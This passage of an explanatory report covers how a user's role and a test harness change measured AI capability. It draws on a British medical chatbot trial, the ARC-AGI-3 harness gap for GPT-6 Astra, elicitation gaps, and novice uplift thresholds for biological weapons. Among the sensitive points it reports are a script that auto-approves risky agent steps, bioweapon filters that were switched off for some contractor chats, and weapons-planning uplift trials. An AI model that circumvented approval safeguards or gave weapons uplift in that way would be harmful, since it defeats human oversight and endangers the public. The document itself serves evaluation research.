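| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent | Shares the planning and the work |
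| Consultant | Gives advice and preferences | Leads the planning and the work |
| Approver | Approves risky steps and helps when the agent is stuck | Does the rest alone |
| Observer | Watches, and can stop the agent | Does everything alone |

The two schemes use "consultant" differently: for Morris and colleagues it is an AI that responds when a person calls on it, while for Feng and colleagues it is a person whom the agent calls on. Feng and colleagues also use "operator" only for the most hands-on of their five user roles, a narrower sense than the h in S(m, h, e, t).

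Companies have begun to apply such scales to their own work. Anthropic, for example, rates how far its model Claude, rather than a person, leads a piece of AI research.

### Should a level trigger legal duties?

China's new rules test the idea on a large scale. In 2026, its industry ministry issued a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which takes effect in January 2027, and another for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect in July 2027. The second is the country's first mandatory national safety standard for those levels, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

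The best argument for such a trigger is that it ties a company's duties to what it tells its customers. If a carmaker tells people they can stop watching the road, it should be responsible for what happens while they aren't watching. Chinese carmakers used to respond to crashes by saying that the feature was only an assistant and the driver hadn't paid attention. City News Service reports that under the new standards, carmakers will bear some of the legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. A car's level is also known before the first one is sold, when there are no crash statistics.

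The Chinese standard uses the level to determine which rules apply. It separately requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. This is the right way to use J3016, whose 2026 edition states that it is not a safety standard.

The main objection is that the regulated company chooses the level. Many US state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only at Level 3 and above. Koopman describes a "Level 2 loophole" in which a company assigns a person to watch its robotaxi, calls the system Level 2 and avoids those laws, although the car may drive just like a Level 4 one. The person might be outside the car and might be watching ten cars at once. Koopman wants regulators to rely on things they can observe, such as whether the vehicle has a driver or any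 driving controls inside. China has a separate standard for Level 2, so companies there gain less by choosing the lower level. That standard covers many cars, since Level 2 systems are in 70.5% of passenger vehicles, according to ministry figures cited by Global Times.

An AI developer could use the same loophole more easily by adding a button that asks the user to approve each risky step. The user would then be an approver instead of an observer, and the agent would drop a level with no change to the model. But a user who approves several hundred steps a day without reading them provides almost no safeguard. A law that relied on approvers would need evidence of how many bad steps they catch.

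I think the human's designed role is close to useless as a trigger for misuse thresholds. A carmaker can reasonably expect most customers to want the car to stay on the road, but someone using a model for a cyber attack has no reason to keep to the intended role and can write a short script that approves everything. The relevant measure for misuse is how little a person needs to do for the attack to succeed.

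That quantity can be measured, at least in principle. Feng and colleagues suggest, as an early idea for evaluating autonomy, finding the least user involvement with which an agent still meets a set standard of performance. An evaluator could start with a user who only observes, then add help step by step until the success rate reached, say, 50%. The result would specify both the user's role and the standard of performance. It would hold only for the people who gave the help, because one hint from an expert may help more than an afternoon of work by a novice.

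## Medical questions: a model that does well alone and poorly with its users

A user's help sometimes lowers an agent's success rate. When it does, Feng and colleagues' suggestion to add help until the agent succeeds often enough doesn't make sense. In a British trial, three chatbots named a relevant illness in about 95% of cases when researchers gave them the full description, but members of the public who used the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases.

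*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes the trial. A preprint appeared in April 2025. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are now about two years old.

### How the trial worked

The 1,298 participants were adults in the UK who signed up through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and received £2.25 each. Each worked through up to two of ten invented scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The scenarios described symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included irrelevant details. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

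Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses.

Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. The researchers also gave each scenario to each model 60 times with no participant involved.

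| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | a little under half | no significant difference from people with a model |

The "little under half" is calculated from the published odds (successes divided by failures), which were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a model (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The uplift was therefore negative for naming conditions, while there was no clear uplift in either direction for choosing an action. Across all groups, people chose the correct action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

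### Where the right answer got lost

Part of the loss occurred before the models had given any useful response. GPT-4o's responses included a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants, Llama 3's in 67.0% and Command R+'s in 73.2%, all well below the models' scores alone. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. A doctor would normally ask about other symptoms, since patients often don't know which ones matter.

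The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Another model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and one recommended the Australian emergency number. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage in nearly the same words and got opposite advice. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, the person who described the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who described a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room.

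Participants then often failed to use correct suggestions. Even assuming that every correct final answer came from the chatbot, they kept a correct suggestion only about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants listed an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have done almost as well. Ashby's law predicts this result for users who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones.

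The ranking of the models also changed between stages. Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions when tested alone and highest in conversation with users, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions in the end. Some of the intervals overlap, so chance may explain part of this. Still, a developer who picked the model with the best score alone could not have been sure of picking the best one for users.

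### Exam questions and simulated users

Companies often test a model's medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 such questions on the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's exam score with the results of the people who used it. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. The two were also largely uncorrelated, which is a bigger problem than the gap itself. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

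One reason a model does worse with users is that an exam question already contains the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that a benchmark of ready-made cases skips the stage at which a patient turns a vague complaint into a description, and calls this the "preformulation gap".

The researchers also tried simulating the user, which seems an easy way to put that stage back. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much better than people did. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none.

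Bean and colleagues tested whether the simulation could show which scenarios people would find hard by fitting a line through the scenario scores for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated patients was also ten points easier for people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 for the course of action and from −0.17 to −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per line, these estimates are very uncertain and a modest relationship could have gone undetected, but they do not support replacing people with simulations.

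Studies outside medicine have also found that simulated users misrepresent how well an AI agent does with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks in which a user asks an agent for help. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which raised the agents' success rates above those with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested online shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a constant.

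Simulators may improve, but they are hard to evaluate. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) finds that a simulator can score well on existing criteria, such as resemblance to human language, without giving useful feedback about an agent.

### Would newer models close the gap?

In response to the trial, OpenAI said it had since phased out the tested model and that its current models answer health questions much better, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. The company cited internal data. Bean and colleagues agree that newer models are likely to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

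Nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models. The Oxford team plans similar studies over time and in other countries. The closest match is a Chinese trial in which laypeople used either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists the trial as completed, but its results don't seem to be public.

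Models have had mixed results in tests without human users. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 cases, ten times each. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 74%, with o1-mini scoring highest. The newer GPT-5 scored lower and was the only model to miss an emergency in some runs. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health to advise the public on how urgently to seek care. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation in which it recommended a check-up within a day or two, instead of hospital, for more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, if the description mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms.

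*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) came closer to a real conversation by giving 11 models patients' statements a piece at a time. After each piece, the model had to recommend one of four actions to take now. The score was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights the four actions equally, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one. Without special instructions, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4. With a short prompt about the task, they scored between 46.9 and 63.4.

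A more promising approach is to let the model lead the questioning, as a doctor would. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), a system called AMIE interviewed patients before real clinic appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. This approach addresses the problem of patients leaving out information, but the 90% figure doesn't show which diagnosis patients would have picked from the list by themselves. *SymptomAI* (2026) tested the questioning directly by randomly assigning people to five interview styles, from a fixed medical questionnaire to a free conversation, and collected 13,917 conversations about real symptoms. Because of its size, the study had to rely on AI-generated reference diagnoses, so an error common to both AI systems could be counted as correct.

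### Pairs of people and AI in other fields

Medical training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which doctors with a chatbot barely outperformed doctors without one, and another in which AI assistance didn't improve radiologists' performance. In both, the AI alone did better than the assisted doctors.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, pairs of a person and an AI scored lower than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Pairs did better than the person alone when the person outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person.

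Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second figure, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Without that test, an experiment can show that AI helps people, but not whether the AI would have done better without them.

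AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied so much that the average predicts little about any one task. In an exploratory analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Bean and colleagues recruited for the British trial through a crowdwork site, so people worried about their own health might do better with a chatbot than the trial's participants did.

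In forecasting, a person can make a strong model's results worse without misusing it. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar et al., 2026) compared how well AI models, 346 managers and three trained investors predicted which new ventures would raise the most money. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered nearly four in five pairs of ventures correctly, and the best people about three in five, according to Michigan Ross, Csaszar's business school. No combination of people and AI beat the best model. But the researchers combined the forecasts statistically, according to NYU Stern, another business school. The result is therefore about averaging, and is little evidence of what a manager would do after talking to the model.

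Some arithmetic shows why averaging can hurt. Let σ_m and σ_h be the typical errors of the model and the person. If their errors are independent, the squared error of a simple average is

(σ_m² + σ_h²) / 4

This is smaller than the model's own σ_m² only if σ_h² is less than 3σ_m², so the person's typical error must be less than about 1.7 times the model's. If both tend to make the same mistakes, the person's error must be smaller still. Giving the person less weight would avoid most of the loss, but that requires knowing how accurate each of them is.

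When people do consult a model, the results depend much on the person. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that AI assistants improved human forecasts, but it compared assisted forecasters with other people, not with the AI alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a pilot on a betting market, found that most people either copied the model and matched it or used it to confirm their first guess and did worse. A minority questioned the model and did about as well as the market, or better.

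### Consultants who did what the model could not

A person working with a model can also succeed where the model alone fails. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with consultants at the Boston Consulting Group in spring 2024, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*. Of the 573 who began, 487 finished both assigned tasks. One group had GPT-4 and a short training in using it, and the other had a similar training in search engines and programming websites.

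The three tasks were cleaning data with code, answering questions about statistics, and building a model to predict football results. The designers chose problems that ChatGPT got wrong if the user simply let it answer. With its help, consultants scored 49, 20 and 17 percentage points higher than the control group on the three tasks.

The measured uplift depends on how the task is scored. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that on the coding task the consultants with ChatGPT came within 14 points of professional data scientists working without AI, while the control group was 63 points behind. These scores count correct steps. Five people with ChatGPT and nobody in the control group got a completely correct answer. The uplift would therefore have been small under a threshold that required the finished result, and very large under one based on steps.

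Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the consultants who had used it did no better than the others. They had also become more confident that ChatGPT could solve problems that it couldn't. One session is too short to show what they would learn from months of practice, but in the short run they had the new ability only while they had the model. If the ability were dangerous, a developer who could cut off access would have some protection, unless users had learned the skill or had their own copy of the model.

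### When a user raises or lowers the score

Suppose that a model answers correctly with probability s when it has the whole task. A user sees the answer, keeps a correct one with probability k, and replaces a wrong one with a correct one with probability r. Together they succeed with probability

S(m, h) = s · k + (1 − s) · r

This is higher than s only if the user corrects more answers than they spoil, that is, if (1 − s) · r is greater than s · (1 − k).

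If the model is right 95% of the time, a user has few mistakes to fix. Even a user who fixes half of them has to keep more than 97% of the model's correct answers to do better than the model alone. If the model is right only 20% of the time, a user who fixes just a tenth of its mistakes can lose almost 40% of its correct answers and still do better. This fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found.

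A model often does better or worse with a user than alone, but the formula assumes that it does equally well. The British participants told the chatbots too little, which cut the share of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition to around 70% before anyone had judged an answer. A user who splits a hard task into steps and checks each one, as a consultant could, may get answers that the model wouldn't reach in a single attempt.

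Tasks that arrive in writing and end with a written answer are an exception. A user could paste in the whole task and copy out the answer, which makes k equal to 1 and r equal to 0. That user gets exactly the model's own score, so the model's score alone is a guaranteed minimum for them. But a patient has a pain and some worries, not a written case, and a novice in a laboratory still has to do the experiment.

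So a model-alone score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what people achieve with the model. Whether they do better or worse than the model alone depends on how often the model is wrong, how much of the problem they describe to it, and whether they can recognise a correct answer. A developer would be wrong to discount a high score on a dangerous task because of the British trial, since its participants were dealing with a made-up illness for £2.25, and someone planning an attack has more reason to practise. Any trial with users can record whether the model offered the right answer and whether the user accepted it, as Bean and colleagues did. A low success rate is much less reassuring if the model usually offered the right answer.

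## One model, two scores: the operator's work inside a test harness

Even when the researchers in the British medical trial tested each chatbot alone, someone had to decide what to tell it and how to ask. Every model-alone test includes this work, and it can change the result as much as switching to a new model can.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI systems' reasoning, published two scores for it on the same set of games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

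### Games without instructions

The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. Ten members of the public attempted each game, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, says that a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it.

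The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the level scores

(h / a)²

with h/a capped at 1.15. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level gets nothing, and later levels count for more. A score of 62.7% is therefore not the share of games won. A model could finish every level and still score 62.7% if it took about 26% more actions than the human each time.

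### What the two harnesses do

A language model doesn't retain earlier requests. In a long game, each new request must include any information the model needs about previous moves, so somebody has to decide what the harness keeps.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to itself, and the harness carries them forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, it also keeps the reasoning that the model produces before a reply, which the user doesn't see. When the conversation gets long, it condenses the earlier part, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

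ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

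The two headline scores are the best for each harness and come from different effort settings. Astra scored higher with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter harness than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The Adapter runs also cost less, at roughly $17,000 to $23,500 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs. ARC Prize reports single runs, not averages, so the differences of a point or two among the Adapter scores may be due to chance. The gap between the harnesses is much larger and appears at all six settings.

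### Is the Standard harness neutral?

At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize intended its official leaderboard to use no harness. It gave models no tools and a short prompt that began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." But someone still had to decide how to handle the model's memory.

OpenAI examined those decisions after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two causes. The official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI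 had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an effect in the same direction.

Even the time available for testing can affect a score. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that Anthropic model, which was tested at only one effort setting because the testing window was short.

ARC Prize still treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test. Every model gets the same interface, so a company can't gain an advantage by building better software around its model. ARC Prize also believes a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with that interface.

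*ARC-AGI-3* also warns that a harness can contain the solution. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing three of the games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such scores partly measure the human intelligence that went into the harness. As an extreme demonstration, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

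This worry applies much less to the Provider Adapter. Its two memory settings are not specific to puzzle games, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Testing every model under identical conditions can also be unfair. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it may handicap them more than it does a competitor's models. Human players, by comparison, remember why they made their last move. ARC Prize now plans to report both results and label each.

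OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Its results table compares this with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Those two scores come from ARC Prize's official harness, but a footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed. TNW, a technology news site, reports that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, including in its own coverage. In the official harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, a very large improvement even without the memory features. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

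### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance that an evaluator brings out of a model and what a skilled user later obtains from the same model:

gap = S(m, none, e_later, t) − S(m, none, e_test, t)

Here e_test is the evaluator's harness and e_later is the best one anyone builds afterwards. The evaluator can't know e_later at test time, so they have to estimate the gap or try to shrink it by working harder on elicitation.

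The scores for Claude Opus 5 show roughly how fast a gap can open. ARC Prize's official score for the model, from July 2026, is 30.16%. By September, NVIDIA had reported 100% on the public games with the same model, using an agent system originally built for engineering work. The system has a long-term memory and a supervisor program that redirects the model when it gets stuck. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims 99.95% with Opus 5 and has published its code. NVIDIA warns that its score and ARC Prize's aren't a controlled comparison, since the effort setting and much else differed, and its result covers only the public games. Still, both teams reported these scores with a model that people could have judged to be poor at the games from its official score.

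Researchers knew about such gains well before these harnesses existed. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques applied after a model's main training and sorted them into five types: teaching the model to use tools, better prompts, software that organises its reasoning, choosing among several answers, and better data for a short round of extra training.

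To compare such different techniques, Davidson and colleagues asked how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a small model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outperformed GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computing power, so the gain on those tests was at least about 20.

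Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The individual estimates are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results. Many of the techniques also help with only one kind of task. Still, the low cost means many people who could never afford to train a frontier model can improve one.

More recent measurements compare the same model under different elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a result by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of programming problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. Starace's own experiment tested five models in three harnesses on tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information online and reading files. In the simplest harness, the model alternated between thinking and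 acting. Another made it write a full plan first, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only about 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones.

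On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured harnesses. This didn't support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Developers therefore can't assume that this dependence will go away as models improve.

The gap is not always large. A study by Gringras (2026) with 62,808 test results found that, with the question format held constant, the harness had little effect on measures of how safely models behave. However, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's finding that elicitation made much more difference than the model version on certain agent tasks.

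### Comparing models and bounding risk

It makes sense to use a common harness to find out which of two models is better. Starace describes a study by Ndzomga (2026) of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, in which the order of the models stayed stable across harnesses while their absolute scores became harder to predict. A stable order is enough for a leaderboard, but a capability threshold is an absolute level, so judging whether a model has reached it depends on the absolute score.

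To bound the risk from a model, a developer needs the best harness it can find, because people who misuse the model will choose their own. Even then, the result is a lower bound on the model's capability, since somebody may build a better harness. METR treats its published measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete as reasonable lower bounds. It spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and did less tuning for the others. Unequal tuning is acceptable for estimating each model's minimum capability, but it makes comparisons between models less fair.

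Suppose a policy required stronger safeguards once a model scored 80% on ARC-AGI-3. The number is invented and the games are harmless, but the scores are real:

| Rule | Harness | Astra's best score | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common harness | Standard | 62.7% | No |
| Best available harness | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | Yes |

Changing the effort setting would not change either answer, because the highest Standard score is 62.7% and the lowest Adapter score is 96.7%. If the policy didn't name a harness, a company could advertise 99.9% to customers and use 62.7% in its safety assessment, and both figures would be accurate.

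Outsiders face the same difficulty when a score is published without its harness. ARC Prize's summary list, *Results*, has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. GPT-6 is listed at 99.95%, and later models from Google and Anthropic at more than 97%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is listed at 72.44%, and readers can't tell from the list alone whether a different harness would raise its score above 80%.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures begin at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. A developer could then keep a common harness and lower the threshold. The buffer's width is hard to choose because the gap varies so much. It was 4 to 6 points for GPT-5.5 on Starace's tasks, 37 points between Astra's two best scores, and roughly 70 for Opus 5, if we accept the loose comparison with NVIDIA's result. A buffer wide enough for Opus 5 would have triggered protective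 measures at 30% instead of 80%, and might also have caught models that no harness could bring close to 80%.

A threshold test should at least use the settings in the developer's own products, because ordinary customers get those on the first day without any skill in elicitation. Beyond that, the developer has to decide how much expert work to put into the harness, though some of that work no longer needs an expert. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote its own programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the guards would move. ARC Prize regards such scores as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

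The "best available" harness can't be one that merely replays the answers. The harness that worked on one game and failed on another is harder to rule out. Its success is poor evidence of general intelligence, but an attacker may need to succeed at only one task, and a harness built for that task would help. Building one could take an expert weeks, but once the expert shares the code, a novice can run it. In the notation S(m, h, e, t), the expert's skill has then moved from h into e. A threshold for novices therefore has to specify which harnesses they can download.

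## Biological weapons thresholds and the trials with novices

Novices matter most in the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, where the fear is that a model could let people with little training make weapons that now require experts. Anthropic has two such thresholds. CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists CB-1 as likely crossed.

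Anthropic's main protection is a set of filters that block dangerous answers, which it developed to meet a safety standard called ASL-3. Anthropic says the standard is mainly about chemical and biological threats from actors with "relatively modest resources and expertise". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters didn't cover some contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

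### The operators in the definitions

Until May 2026, the operators in CB-2 were "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic (2026) says the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about. ConductAtlas adds that the company calls it a clarification, but the two wordings call for different comparisons:

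- Old: S(m, expert team) against S(none, expert team)
- New: S(m, team without the specialist) against S(none, team with the specialist)

A model that cut a capable team's work from three years to one would arguably provide significant help and so meet the old definition, but it would not meet the new one if the team still needed its specialist. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 report on its risks, the blogger TheZvi (2026) finds substitution for scarce expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that path. The new wording does at least give evaluators a human standard for comparison, though very few people meet it.

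Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the High level in this area if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) who want to create a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without a person.

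For its High level, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so that improvements in free chatbots don't raise the baseline (the "boiling frog" problem). Testers can only approximate 2021 conditions, which they do by blocking AI tools on today's internet.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes operators by their resources, as low- to medium-resourced actors, and its test is whether a model's help would add expected harm on a severe scale. A well-funded amateur and a virologist with little money would therefore count differently under Google DeepMind's wording than under OpenAI's.

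Amazon defines its threshold for a non-expert operator, with other publicly available research and tools as the baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, turns this definition into criteria for a trial. To meet them, the model must teach about as well as an experienced teacher with a doctorate, and users must succeed reliably. "Material" uplift must be statistically significant and large enough to matter.

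| Threshold | Operator | Baseline | Number for the uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Not in the definition | None |
| Anthropic CB-2 (since May 2026) | Anyone who would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | What the specialist contributes | None |
| OpenAI High (2025) | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | None |
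| OpenAI Critical (2025) | An expert, or nobody | Not in the definition | None |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Not in the definition | None |
| Amazon | Non-experts with some technical education | Other public research and tools | None |

None of these definitions specifies how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the problem extends beyond biology. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each of the twelve companies it examined below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

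The word "novice" is also imprecise. For biology, Amazon's criteria require at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology and exclude anyone who has completed a biology degree. A biology graduate is too qualified for Amazon's trial but fits Anthropic's description of a CB-1 operator. If Amazon's novices gained nothing from a model, that would be only indirect evidence about CB-1.

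### Trials of plans and written answers

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so in the early trials volunteers planned one instead. RAND, an American research organisation, randomly assigned 15 teams either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI model from the summer of 2023. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

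In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 100 people. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and some people in each group, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4. OpenAI had everyone's answers about the stages of creating a biological threat scored for accuracy out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

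In May 2025, Anthropic reported a larger effect. Participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with Claude Opus 4 and 25% with the internet alone, a 2.53-fold difference. Because the control group scored 25%, no model could have shown more than a fourfold gain. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold and released it under the ASL-3 protections.

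These numbers don't show how much models improved between 2024 and 2025, because the tasks and the scoring differed. But there are good reasons to expect a capable model to be more useful than a search engine for this kind of work. Anthropic points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information. A website also can't help in real time when someone gets stuck.

Amazon's trial compared three groups. One planned an attack with the model from the start, another planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Each participant played an attacker with a life history and a motive. Experts judged each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group had written it. Plans written with the model were sometimes rated equivalent to expert instruction. However, the researchers confirmed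 material uplift only for radiological weapons, so a model can meet one part of Amazon's definition without meeting the rest.

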